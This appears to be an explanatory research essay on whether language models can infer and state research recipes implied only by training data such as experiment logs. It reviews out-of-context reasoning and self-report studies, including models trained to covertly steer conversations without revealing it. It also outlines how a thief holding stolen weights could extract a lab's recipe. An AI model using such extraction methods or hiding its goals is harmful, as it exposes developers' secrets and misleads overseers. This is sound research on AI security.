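# Can a language model state a research recipe that its training documents only imply?

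## What would it mean to learn a recipe that nobody wrote down?

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to infer a fact or rule from evidence spread over many training documents, none of which needs to state it, and to use it when none of those documents is in the prompt. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) named and demonstrated this ability in *Connecting the Dots*. In one example, a model learned only the distances from an unnamed "City 50337" to other cities, then identified it as Paris. They were worried about dangerous knowledge, because a developer can remove every explicit account of how to make a pathogen from the training data and still leave hints in ordinary laboratory protocols. Trade secrets raise the same problem, since the experiment records kept by companies that build language models may together imply know-how that no single record contains.

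### Weights, training and the prompt

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the model better at predicting text. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the files that hold them has a copy of the model.

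Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of documents, which takes much less computing power.

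After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The model can still learn from the prompt, which is the text that a user or another program supplies. If the prompt contains twenty solved examples, the model will often solve a twenty-first problem in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once says "sugar cube", while one that writes out its reasoning first considers a pencil and a candle, rejects both, and settles on a coffee bean. People can read and check those steps.

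### Joining facts and inferring rules

Out-of-context reasoning leaves no written steps to read. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave the earliest definition in *Taken out of context*, where a training document influences the model's answer to a prompt even though it takes some understanding to see how the two are connected. In their standard example, they fine-tuned a model on sentences saying that an invented chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, then gave it a question for Pangolin without mentioning German in the prompt. A model that replied in German had used a sentence from its training.

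In the deductive form of out-of-context reasoning, each fact the model needs appears explicitly in the training data, and the model has to combine them. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. This is easy with a chain of thought, because the model can write down 1989 and then recall that year's laureate. To answer "Camilo José Cela" immediately, it has to find the year and use it without writing it down. Evans acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a model reasoned its way to such an answer or memorised it, so researchers look for combinations of facts that hardly anyone would have written down. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a set of these questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model since superseded, answered 60% correctly when it had to combine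 two facts and 34% when it had to combine three.

The inductive form starts from much less, because each of the many observations in the training data reveals almost nothing on its own. A latent rule, which is an unstated fact, function or regularity, generated these observations. One bus ticket shows the fare for one trip, but with ten thousand tickets you could work out the fare table, including a late-evening discount that isn't printed on any of them. Evans suggests that part of the reasoning in such cases happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit the data.

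Some people dislike the word "reasoning" for this. One commenter on the post in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues announced their results argued that fine-tuning merely links a new name to a concept the model already had. That may well be right about the mechanism, but the definition still applies because it concerns what the model can do after fine-tuning.

### The formal setting

Treutlein and colleagues put the setting into symbols. Call the latent rule $z$. One process, $\varphi_T$, takes $z$ and produces the training documents $D$. Another process, $\varphi_E$, takes the same $z$ and produces the test questions $Q$:

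$$D = \{d_1, \ldots, d_n\} \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z).$$

The experimenter trains the model on $D$ and then asks it the questions in $Q$. The questions must differ in form from the documents, so that continuing a familiar pattern doesn't help. No document from $D$ may appear in the prompt, which rules out in-context learning. A model should be able to answer well only if it has learned $z$ from $D$.

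That last requirement is hard to enforce because a model's answer may be a guess. When asked what an unknown function does, a model will sometimes output "add 14" regardless of its training. Treutlein and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right definition with the probability of that same definition when they asked about a different function. Guessing is a bigger problem for research know-how, because a model trained on the public machine learning literature can produce plenty of sound advice without being trained on any private records.

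### What a laboratory writes down

A research recipe is the set of general choices a laboratory follows when it trains models, together with the conditions under which those choices work. One line of a recipe could be "Halve the learning rate when you double the width of the network", and the next could be "but only with this optimiser". (The learning rate scales how far each training step moves the weights, the width is the number of units in a layer, and the optimiser is the procedure that works out each step.) Security researchers use a related term, "algorithmic insights". The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

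An experiment log is the record of one run: its settings, code, measurements and result. Some laboratories now have software agents write them. The log template in *AutoTrainess* (2026), a project on language models that improve other language models, has the agent append an entry after every iteration, under headings that include motivation, method, training configuration and result. An entry from an imaginary laboratory might look like this:

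```
Run 0417, learning-rate sweep, width 2,048
Motivation: find the best peak learning rate at this width
Settings: 1.2 billion parameters, peak learning rate 0.001
Code: train.py, unchanged since run 0409
Measurements: loss 3.31 at 20% of the run, 2.94 at 60%
Result: completed, final loss 2.79
```

Loss is the model's error in predicting text, so lower is better. The entry belongs to a sweep, a group of runs that differ only in one or a few deliberately varied settings. Suppose the neighbouring runs, at learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.002, ended with losses of 2.83 and 2.86, which makes 0.001 the best of the three. Suppose also that the best learning rate was 0.002 in an older sweep on networks half as wide, and 0.004 in a still older sweep on networks a quarter as wide. Anyone who compared the three sweeps would see that the best learning rate halves when the width doubles, though no entry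 contains that rule.

Real logs are less tidy, since their comments may state the rule outright. If the engineer had written under "Motivation" that the best learning rate halves with each doubling of width, a model trained on the log would only have to remember it. Inductive out-of-context reasoning is required when no comment states the rule and the model has to infer it from the numbers.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a logged run as a set of design choices and their measured consequence. That pairing makes logs attractive as training data. The researchers have already fine-tuned a small model on public logs, and it forecasts loss curves as well as the best general-purpose model they tested.

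### Four ways to have a rule

Learning the halving rule could mean being able to do any of four things with it, and a model that can do one may not be able to do the others.

A model could make predictions that follow the rule, whether or not it could explain them. Given a network of width 4,096, it would predict the lowest loss at a learning rate near 0.0005. Speakers do this with the grammar of their own language, and so do language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, the researchers set aside the sentences that show it directly, picked out the 60,000 remaining sentences that most influenced the model's handling of it, and retrained models without those 60,000. Accuracy on pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammatical point fell further for all 15 than when they removed an equally large random group. The models had learned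 each rule partly from sentences that never displayed it, and the test did not require them to explain the rule.

The counterpart in machine learning is a research world model, which predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give it records with three main parts. The environment is the starting model with its data, budget and evaluation method. The intervention is the change someone made. The gain is the resulting change in score.

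A model could also pick the rule from a list. Zhao and colleagues used a similar test, in which the model has to match the curves of two runs from one sweep to their settings. Three of nine models did no better than chance, while the five strongest were right more than 80% of the time. Such tests are easy to score, but they include the right answer, so a model might recognise the halving rule even if it would never have come up with it.

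Articulation, which means stating the rule in words or code when asked, is more demanding. In the experiments of Treutlein and colleagues, models predicted outputs like those in their training data much more reliably than they stated the rule behind them. One of the researchers later checked whether models that predicted a function well on inputs outside the training range also tended to define it correctly. The correlation was only about 0.16. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a quick calculation in a comment thread, on fine-tuned versions of a model that is now several generations old.

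But stating is sometimes the easier task. When Berglund and colleagues trained models on plain descriptions of chatbots, even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions but were worse at behaving as described. This is likely because models are best at tasks that resemble their training, and these models were trained on statements. If so, a model trained on experiment logs, which are mostly instances, should find it harder to state the recipe than to make predictions.

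Finally, a model could state when the rule stops holding. Wang and colleagues report a case involving an optimiser called Muon. A simple statistical predictor, which relies on the most similar past experiments, forecast that a Muon variant would improve the score in Nanochat, another training set-up, by 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of error in predicting text), because changes of this kind had mostly helped in other environments. The score got worse by 0.036. Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon, so the change only looked like the earlier ones. A language model given the description of Nanochat but no past records forecast a worsening of 0.035. That forecast covers only one case, however. Someone who wants to use the recipe elsewhere needs the condition under which the rule fails, stated in a form that applies to set-ups nobody has tried.

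### If the weights were stolen

Suppose that a developer trains an internal model to help its own researchers. The company has a playbook that sets out its research recipe for new staff, and it keeps the playbook out of the training data because it is among the most valuable things the company owns. It includes its experiment logs because they make the model useful. Such logs keep accumulating, and *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that agents now accelerate experiments across OpenAI's research teams. If somebody then steals the weights, could they get the recipe from the model?

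Security planning tends to treat model weights and algorithmic insights as separate assets. A company can lock weights away on a few servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that insights are spread across source code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and people's heads. Their main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, so that few people and machines have access to all of them. They accept that a company might reasonably guard its weights more heavily than its insights, or the reverse, but note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. For example, a thief can read the network's dimensions from the files. A model trained on every team's logs could reveal far more, because it might combine the separated insights in a single object that can be copied.

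How much the thief gains depends on what the model can do with the latent rules in those logs. If the model can only predict results, the thief can propose thousands of settings and keep those with the best forecasts. The developer will never see the queries, but this search is slow and requires some idea of what to try. A model that can pick the right rule from a list would help a rival that had already narrowed its options to half a dozen techniques. A model that can state the rules would give the thief the playbook in answer to a question, and if it could also state the conditions under which each rule holds, the thief would have little need for the original. A developer runs less of this risk if it keeps its logs in a database and places them in the prompt when a researcher needs them, as Wang and colleagues did with their records, because the weights then hold nothing learned from the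 logs.

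## What did the first experiments show?

*Connecting the Dots* tested inductive out-of-context reasoning on five small problems. The researchers chose the latent rule in each problem, so they could check whether a model had found it. Most of the work used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The researchers also tried Llama 3, a Meta model with downloadable weights, on one problem. The experiments established that the ability exists, but the problems are so simple that it is harder to tell how far it extends.

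In all five experiments, the training documents were short questions with answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a model to produce the answers. For the GPT models, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers use the modified model but doesn't give them access to its weights. They didn't train the models on the kinds of questions they planned to ask about the rule, with one exception in the experiment on functions.

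### Naming a city from distances

The Locations experiment replaces the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as City 50337. One training document contains a question about the distance in kilometres between Santiago and City 50337, with the answer 11,800. Another contains a question about the direction of City 50337 from Kinshasa, and the answer is north. Every document opens with the same instruction, which says that the model works for a GPS company that encodes the world's cities as ID numbers. This makes clear from the start that the code stands for a real city.

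The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, because a nearby city could give the answer away. A place 20 km from Versailles, for example, is almost certainly Paris. A model might also have memorised real distances during pretraining and matched them. To prevent this, the researchers added a random error of up to 200 km in either direction, converted about half of the distances to miles and rounded everything to the nearest hundred.

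Each hidden city had 5,000 documents, covering 500 known cities, two kinds of question and five phrasings. Another 45 documents for each hidden city compared it with the other four and with itself. The five cities had 25,225 documents in total, and the model saw each document once.

The researchers did this with ten copies of GPT-3.5, changing the code names and phrasings each time. For known cities that had not appeared in training, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average, slightly more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. When asked which city a code stood for, the models were right 56% of the time.

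The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions. If the options are France and the countries around it, even a model with no fine-tuning tends to choose France because it lies in the middle of the others, so the researchers offered France alongside other neighbours of Belgium. In another test, the model had to pick a common local food. For Paris, the options were boeuf bourguignon, beef Wellington and dishes from Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany. To answer, a model has to get from the code to the country and from the country to the dish without writing anything down. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random pick.

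The researchers chose the five hidden cities because they are famous. When they hid Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. This is a significant limitation if the latent rule is part of a research recipe. The most valuable parts of a recipe are presumably those that depart from common practice, and a model strongly biased towards famous answers might state the textbook rule instead.

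### Ruling out lucky guesses

A model without fine-tuning is a poor baseline for ruling out guessing, because it usually refuses to identify City 50337. Its score is then close to zero, so any fine-tuned model looks good by comparison.

This is why the researchers compared each model with itself on shuffled questions, measuring, for instance, how often it answered "Paris" whichever hidden city they asked about. Suppose there are $n$ hidden items, with questions $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ and $n$ different right answers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, and write $p(a \mid q)$ for the probability that the model answers $a$ to question $q$. Then

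$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p(a_i \mid q_i), \qquad \text{baseline} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(a_i \mid q_j).$$

The probabilities of different answers to one question cannot add up to more than 1, so the baseline is at most $1/n$, which is 20% for five cities and about 5% for nineteen functions. A model that answers "Paris" to every question gets 20% on both measures. To score above its baseline, a model has to connect particular codes with particular cities.

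Sometimes a model gives irrelevant replies to some questions, which lowers its baseline below $1/n$ and makes the baseline too easy to beat. For the multiple-choice questions about cities, the researchers went back to using the model without fine-tuning as the baseline, since it does answer when given options.

### Writing down a function

Functions is closer to an experiment log, because each document pairs an input with an output, much as a log pairs settings with a result. The researchers used 19 functions on whole numbers, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each function had a name of six random letters. A training document was a few lines in the programming language Python:

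```
from functions import kwoats, adarnq
out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

The answer here is −19, which you get if you divide −75 by 4 and round down, but also if you add 56, so nobody could identify the function from this document alone. There were 96,000 documents, with inputs from −99 to 98. About half were like this one, or roughly 13 for each combination of function and input. In the other half, the model had to add or subtract functions or numbers, or feed the output of one function into another. These documents covered only eight of the functions. The researchers wanted to see whether a model could combine the other functions too, and found the task too hard without some practice.

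After training, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to define each function in Python, then ran the code to check its outputs. The model could define most of the simple functions, but it struggled with affine functions, which multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2.

The model's results on the simple functions were erratic. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, which suggests it had learned that the function adds a constant but couldn't produce the right one. The researchers did not know why it could define one function and not the other. Some of the random names also caused errors. If a name began with "py", the model might output a fragment of Python's internal notation instead of a definition.

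The researchers repeated the experiment with addition and subtraction of constants up to 1,000, because GPT-3.5 may have seen functions like x + 14 many times in pretraining. The models could define even x + 883, which makes it unlikely that they were succeeding only on functions whose inputs and outputs they had memorised.

Models could also work backwards from an output to an input. Language models often fail to reverse a relation that appears in only one direction in their training data, but they had already learned to invert simple arithmetic in pretraining. They were worse at combining functions. On functions without practice documents, they beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to feed one function into another, and by 20% when they had to add or subtract two. A research recipe consists largely of such combinations. For example, the right learning rate may depend on both the width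 of the network and the optimiser.

### A rule without a name

In Locations and Functions, the code name signals that there is something to infer and gives the model a label to attach the answer to. Experiment logs have no code name for the halving rule.

The researchers designed Mixture of Functions to test whether a model can learn a function without being given a name for it. They used five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x divided by 2 and rounded down, and the remainder when x is divided by 2. They fine-tuned each model on two of them. Each document used one of the two, picked at random, and showed three inputs with their outputs. If the two functions are x − 1 and 3x, for example, one document shows 76 becoming 75, 45 becoming 44 and −19 becoming −20, and the next shows −26 becoming −78. Nothing in the 6,000 documents names a function or indicates that there are two.

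GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. It did poorly at picking out the two functions from the list of five, though better than its baseline. (A random guess would be right a tenth of the time, since there are ten possible pairs.) It also beat the baseline when the researchers asked how many functions there were, or what the largest possible output was for a given input. The scores varied a lot between fine-tuned models and depended on the wording of the prompt. It helped to show the model a training-style prompt with the answers blanked out before asking the question.

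Owain Evans, the senior author, called this result "not that impressive" in a 2024 interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. He explained that the experiment tested the theory that a model needs a name for the rule, and the theory turned out to be wrong. But the models did badly at the task without names, which matters to anyone interested in logs. The researchers also made the task easier by offering the functions as options, so no model had to write the pair down unaided.

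### Noisy and scrambled evidence

Experiment results are noisy, since two runs with identical settings can end with slightly different losses. The data in Coins is also noisy, because the rule shows up only in frequencies. Each document reports one flip of one of four coins. Two are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. The bias was 0.7 for half of the fine-tuned models and 0.8 for the other half. Telling a 0.7 bias from a 0.8 bias with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, and the models got 1,500 flips of each coin.

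The researchers then asked the models whether a biased coin had landed on its favoured side 70 or 80 times out of 100. Every model leaned towards 80, but those trained on the stronger bias leaned further. The researchers could tell from the size of the lean which bias 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4 had trained on.

So the information had reached the weights, but the models trained on 0.7 still did not answer correctly. A thief with a single stolen model would have no other model to compare it with and would get "80". The training itself may be part of the problem. Even when only predicting flips, the models exaggerated the bias, giving a probability above 0.9 to an outcome that occurred 80% of the time. The researchers checked whether the models were accurately reporting this exaggerated bias, but the results were inconclusive.

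Parity Learning uses eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each document shows whether the sum of four, five or six of them, sometimes with repeats, is odd or even. The documents contain no noise, but a single document gives no information about the value of any one variable. A person would write the documents as equations and solve them together. After training on 32,000 documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a single variable a probability of 80% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values, for example to work out which of two words a short program would print.

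For some of these uses, the researchers had to put worked examples with other variables in the prompt, because the models had seen so many answers of 0 and 1 in fine-tuning that they had trouble giving any other kind. A model fine-tuned only on experiment logs could similarly answer questions about the recipe with more log entries.

### Was fine-tuning really better than the prompt?

On all five tasks, GPT-3.5 did better after fine-tuning than with in-context learning, where the researchers put the documents in its prompt. With in-context learning, it essentially failed at Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, and on the two function tasks it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned models. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to find a pattern more easily when the evidence is in its prompt.

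The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the prompt held at most 200 documents, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant to a given question. Treutlein and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, since increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. They are probably right about Coins, where 200 flips are more than the 122 needed. But they also didn't let the model write out a chain of thought. As Evans describes in the interview, a model that sees several inputs and outputs of a function could assume the function is linear and solve for the coefficients, which is much harder without writing anything down.

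The researchers had also picked the tasks to demonstrate inductive out-of-context reasoning, and made no special effort to improve the results from prompting. GPT-4o, a newer model that OpenAI released in 2024, did better than GPT-3.5 at Locations with the documents in its prompt, but still worse than the fine-tuned models. A developer deciding whether to train on its logs or put them in the prompt can't learn much from this comparison, especially if its model can reason at length before answering.

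The researchers conclude that the models probably learned the rules during fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model might instead memorise its training documents, recall some of them when it gets a question, and only then work out the rule. This is unlikely, because GPT-3.5 could not work out most of the rules even with 200 documents in its prompt.

### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

The researchers fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much with GPT-4. They used the same documents and settings for both models, although they had chosen the settings by testing them on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still had the higher average score on all four tasks. In Coins, for instance, it could tell a biased coin from a fair one, which GPT-3.5 could not.

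In Locations, GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at the training task, with an error of about 180 km instead of 280 km. On the other three tasks, it was no better at predicting new examples of the kind it had trained on, but it did better on the questions about the rule. A developer might therefore test an older model, find that it can predict results but not explain them, and wrongly decide that training on logs is safe. A newer model might predict the same logs equally well and also be able to state the rules.

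But two models are not enough to establish a trend. OpenAI does not publish how it built them or how its fine-tuning service works, so something other than size may account for the difference. The results with Llama 3 are mixed. The researchers trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on Parity Learning, using 384,000 documents, and both beat the baseline. The smaller version was better at stating the values of the variables, and the larger one was better at some of the tasks that required using them. In the interview, Evans guessed that future models might not do much better on these particular tasks.

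### How far this is from a realistic case

Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. They had built special datasets in which every document was relevant to a latent rule, but in realistic training data the evidence for any one rule is spread among many irrelevant documents. That should make the inference harder, though they add that more varied data might also help.

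On the other hand, Evans said the team did not search thoroughly for the best training settings, use the strongest models available, or know how best to prompt a model to reveal what it had learned. The figures are therefore closer to a lower bound on what those models can do than to an upper bound. Most of the results surprised Evans, who had informally asked several alignment researchers beforehand whether such experiments would work and had mostly been told no.

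The interviewer also asked whether a model trained on the machine learning literature could come up with new theories of deep learning, which is close to the question of research recipes. Evans replied that this goes far beyond the experiments, but that a model which has seen thousands of network designs might recognise a structure that humans never noticed. Evans didn't expect this from the models due that year. The same answer suggests that a model probably learns a hidden structure because the structure improves its predictions, and is unlikely to learn one that it can't use while predicting. By that reasoning, a model trained on logs would learn the halving rule only if the rule helped it predict the numbers in the logs.

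### Reruns on newer models

Very few people seem to have repeated these experiments. The only rerun of Locations and Functions found so far is in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* by Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), who mainly wanted to explain the effect. They used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model with downloadable weights. They kept its original weights fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to chosen layers.

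With adapters in every layer, Gemma learned from the documents but showed almost no ability to answer questions about the hidden city or function. It did well on questions about the function 3x + 2 when it had a single adapter in an early or middle layer. It had some success with Tokyo as the hidden city, but only when the adapter was in one of a few middle layers. Wang, Engels and colleagues suspect that a single adapter works better because it has less room to overfit (learn the peculiarities of the training documents). Adapters themselves can't be the obstacle, since the Llama 3 models in *Connecting the Dots* also used them.

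The rerun confirms that a model from another company can do two more of the tasks, but the results depend heavily on technical choices. A laboratory that trained a model on its logs would choose its method for other reasons, such as cost or accuracy, and could unintentionally make the model better or worse at stating the recipe.

No one seems to have published a rerun on a leading model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much higher the scores would be today. Researchers have been more interested in other kinds of latent rule. Evans's March 2026 reading list has only three later works under the inductive heading. One is the rerun on Gemma. In another, a model trained on many separate financial decisions, always in favour of the riskier option, then describes itself as fond of risk.

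## Can models describe rules picked up from many separate decisions?

Much of a research recipe is a way of making choices, rather than a single fact like the name of a hidden city or the definition of a function. A team has to decide how much extra compute to use for a lower loss, for example, or when to give up speed for a more stable run. Logs contain many such choices because they record what people tried, kept and abandoned. Since 2025, several groups have trained models on large numbers of decisions that follow one unstated policy, then asked the models to describe that policy.

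### Risky bets and a word game

Betley and colleagues introduced this kind of test in early 2025, with the risky financial decisions as one example. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran three of the experiments on models with downloadable weights. In the first, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over smaller guaranteed rewards. They then asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, how it would rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100, and what its fine-tuning had taught it to do when choosing between two lotteries. All of its answers indicated a preference for risk.

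That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the options are "risk" and "safety", a model that has learned nothing will pick the right word about half the time. The experiment on insecure code has the same weakness. After training on code with security flaws, Alibaba's model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B described its code as insecure in 82% of its answers, but some of the questions offered only two options.

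The model could also have learned to describe itself badly in general. To see whether the two self-descriptions had anything in common, Bozoukov and colleagues captured the effect of each kind of training as a steering vector, a fixed addition to a network's internal activity. When they applied the insecure-code vector and asked about risk, only about a tenth of the answers described a taste for risk. When they applied the risk vector and asked about code, about a fifth described writing insecure code. So the models had probably learned something specific to each task.

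The word game is harder to pass by luck. Gemma 2 27B learned to steer a conversation until the other person said "ring", without using the word or revealing what it was doing. Another copy learned to do the same with "spring". When later asked about their target word, the models gave answers that fitted it 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring". Some questions were open-ended, such as asking for a dictionary definition of the word or a film title containing it. Others contained strong hints. One listed ten words, including "ring", and another told the model that the user had just said "ring" and asked how it felt.

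*Introspection Adapters* (2026), which builds on this work by training models to report what they have learned, says that models' self-descriptions are unreliable without such training. A one-word description would also be of little use to someone who wanted a recipe. A rival told that "this laboratory takes risks" would still need to know which risks, and how much the laboratory gives up for them.

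### Tastes that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead. They invented 100 shoppers, most of them named after well-known characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor chose between refrigerators. Each shopper's options differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. These preference weights are separate from the network's own weights. A positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative one means less.

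The character always picks the option with the higher weighted total. Call the two options $a$ and $b$, and write $\omega_i$ for the preference weight on attribute $i$. The character chooses $a$ if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i \, \frac{a_i - b_i}{\max_i - \min_i} > 0.$$

Dividing by the range of each attribute puts decibels and gallons on the same scale.

In one decision, the fictional spy Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems. The table uses the options from the experiment, but the ranges and preference weights are made up for illustration.

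| Attribute | A | B | Range | Difference | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 700 | −0.47 | −30 | +14.1 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 30 | +0.10 | +80 | +8.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 8 | +0.25 | −60 | −15.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 40 | +0.35 | +50 | +17.5 |
| Filtration efficiency (%) | 97 | 95 | 20 | +0.10 | −90 | −9.0 |

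The products add up to 15.6, so this Bourne takes system A. He likes noise and a long hose, and dislikes clean air. The training document contains the two lists of attributes and the letter "A", but none of the preference weights. It would look the same if Bourne cared only about the length of the hose, so a model has to combine many such choices to work out the weights.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices for each character, or 5,000 in total. They then checked what the models had learned by giving them 50 new choices per character and running a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the preference weights that best account for a series of either-or choices. The results followed the original random weights closely, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match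 and 0 means no relation.)

To ask about the rule, the researchers then showed the model a pair of options and had it rate how heavily it had weighted each of the five attributes, from −100 to 100. The model had to reply with only the five numbers, so it couldn't reason in writing, and it couldn't see its earlier choices. The researchers asked ten times per character and averaged the replies.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that GPT-4o was actually using, and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Both correlations are well above chance, but the reports were imprecise. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean the model got the direction of a preference right about two times in three.

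A language model can give a sensible account of almost any decision without drawing on what it learned in training. It has read plenty of advice about buying a home, so if its training had given Macbeth ordinary tastes, it could say that Macbeth valued space and quiet and be right. Random weights help rule this out, because they make Macbeth as likely to want a small condo as a large one. The fine-tuned models might still have kept some of their original common-sense tastes and been able to guess them. The researchers therefore put the same questions to the models without fine-tuning, and the correlation between those models' answers and the fine-tuned models' weights was only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o mini. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical of much of the research on self-reports, but they credit this experiment with strong controls against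 inferring the answer from the prompt.

A second group of characters shows why the random weights matter. The models had no training on these characters and chose for them by common sense. The models' reports still correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, nearly as strongly as for the random tastes, but common sense could have supplied both the choices and the reports. For a real laboratory, too, the informative cases would be the rules that a well-read outsider would get wrong.

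The experiment's task was also easier in one respect than working from logs would be. The prompt named the five attributes and the rule was always a weighted sum, so the model only had to supply the weights. A log may list a hundred settings, most of which hardly matter, and a rival would first want to know which ones do. In the Functions task of Treutlein and colleagues, the models also had to find the form of the rule, although those rules were simpler.

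If someone already knows the attributes, regression on the model's choices is a better way to get the rule than asking the model. The regression recovered the original preference weights with a correlation of 0.84 or better from 50 ordinary choices per character. A thief who held a model's weights could do the same with very little effort. A rule stated by the model would add a shortlist of what to vary, but the experiment didn't test whether a model could provide one.

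### Fifty examples of a good report

A model may report a rule inaccurately because it has not learned the rule, or because it has learned the rule but is bad at stating it. To look into this, Plunkett and colleagues took the models that had already learned the characters' tastes and trained them to report, fine-tuning them on one correct report for each of 50 characters. They then asked the models about the other 50. They also swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

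The correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. No example in this second round contained the tastes of the characters in the test, so the models must have learned those tastes from the choices. Much of the information was evidently in the models' weights before this second round. The best result the researchers know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

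The researchers used the original random weights as the correct answers in this training, although the models had learned slightly different ones. They did this because the differences probably reflected common sense, such as a lingering preference for larger condos, and they didn't want the models to improve merely by learning to report those differences.

The gain carried over to the characters with ordinary tastes. After training on reports for all 100 original characters, the correlations for the new ones rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The models had never been trained on these characters' choices, so the improvement was not limited to reporting preferences that came from fine-tuning. Some of it may come from learning how to use the scale, for instance that a dislike of noise calls for a negative number. Both sets of decisions were about shopping, and the researchers did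 not test whether the gain extends to other kinds of decision process. *Introspection Adapters* trained models on a more diverse range of behaviours and found broader generalisation.

If a developer asks a model for a recipe and gets a poor answer, that is weak evidence that the model couldn't give the recipe away, because someone who stole the weights could train it to answer better. The thief would need some correct examples to train on, but parts of a recipe are often public or easy to guess. It is unknown whether training the model to report the public parts would also lead it to report the secret ones, but the results with 50 characters make this a reasonable worry.

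### Choosing well long before describing well

Training on choices alone, without any training on reports, can also produce accurate reports if it goes on for long enough. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with random preference weights on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of the 32-billion-weight version had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended tastes, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its own choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively.

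Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but not to describe their choices. The versions with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to point in the wrong direction. A thief who followed the stated recipe might do worse than by ignoring it. The researchers don't have a firm explanation for the negative correlations.

Gemma 4, a newer Google family, did not show this delay, so a developer cannot count on being able to stop training before the reports become accurate. The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings on two sizes of Gemma. In some runs of the larger model, choices and reports improved together. In the other runs that produced good choices, the reports stayed poor to the end. When the researchers let the Qwen3 model write out its reasoning before it reported, its early reports were much better, although they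 tried this on only one training run.

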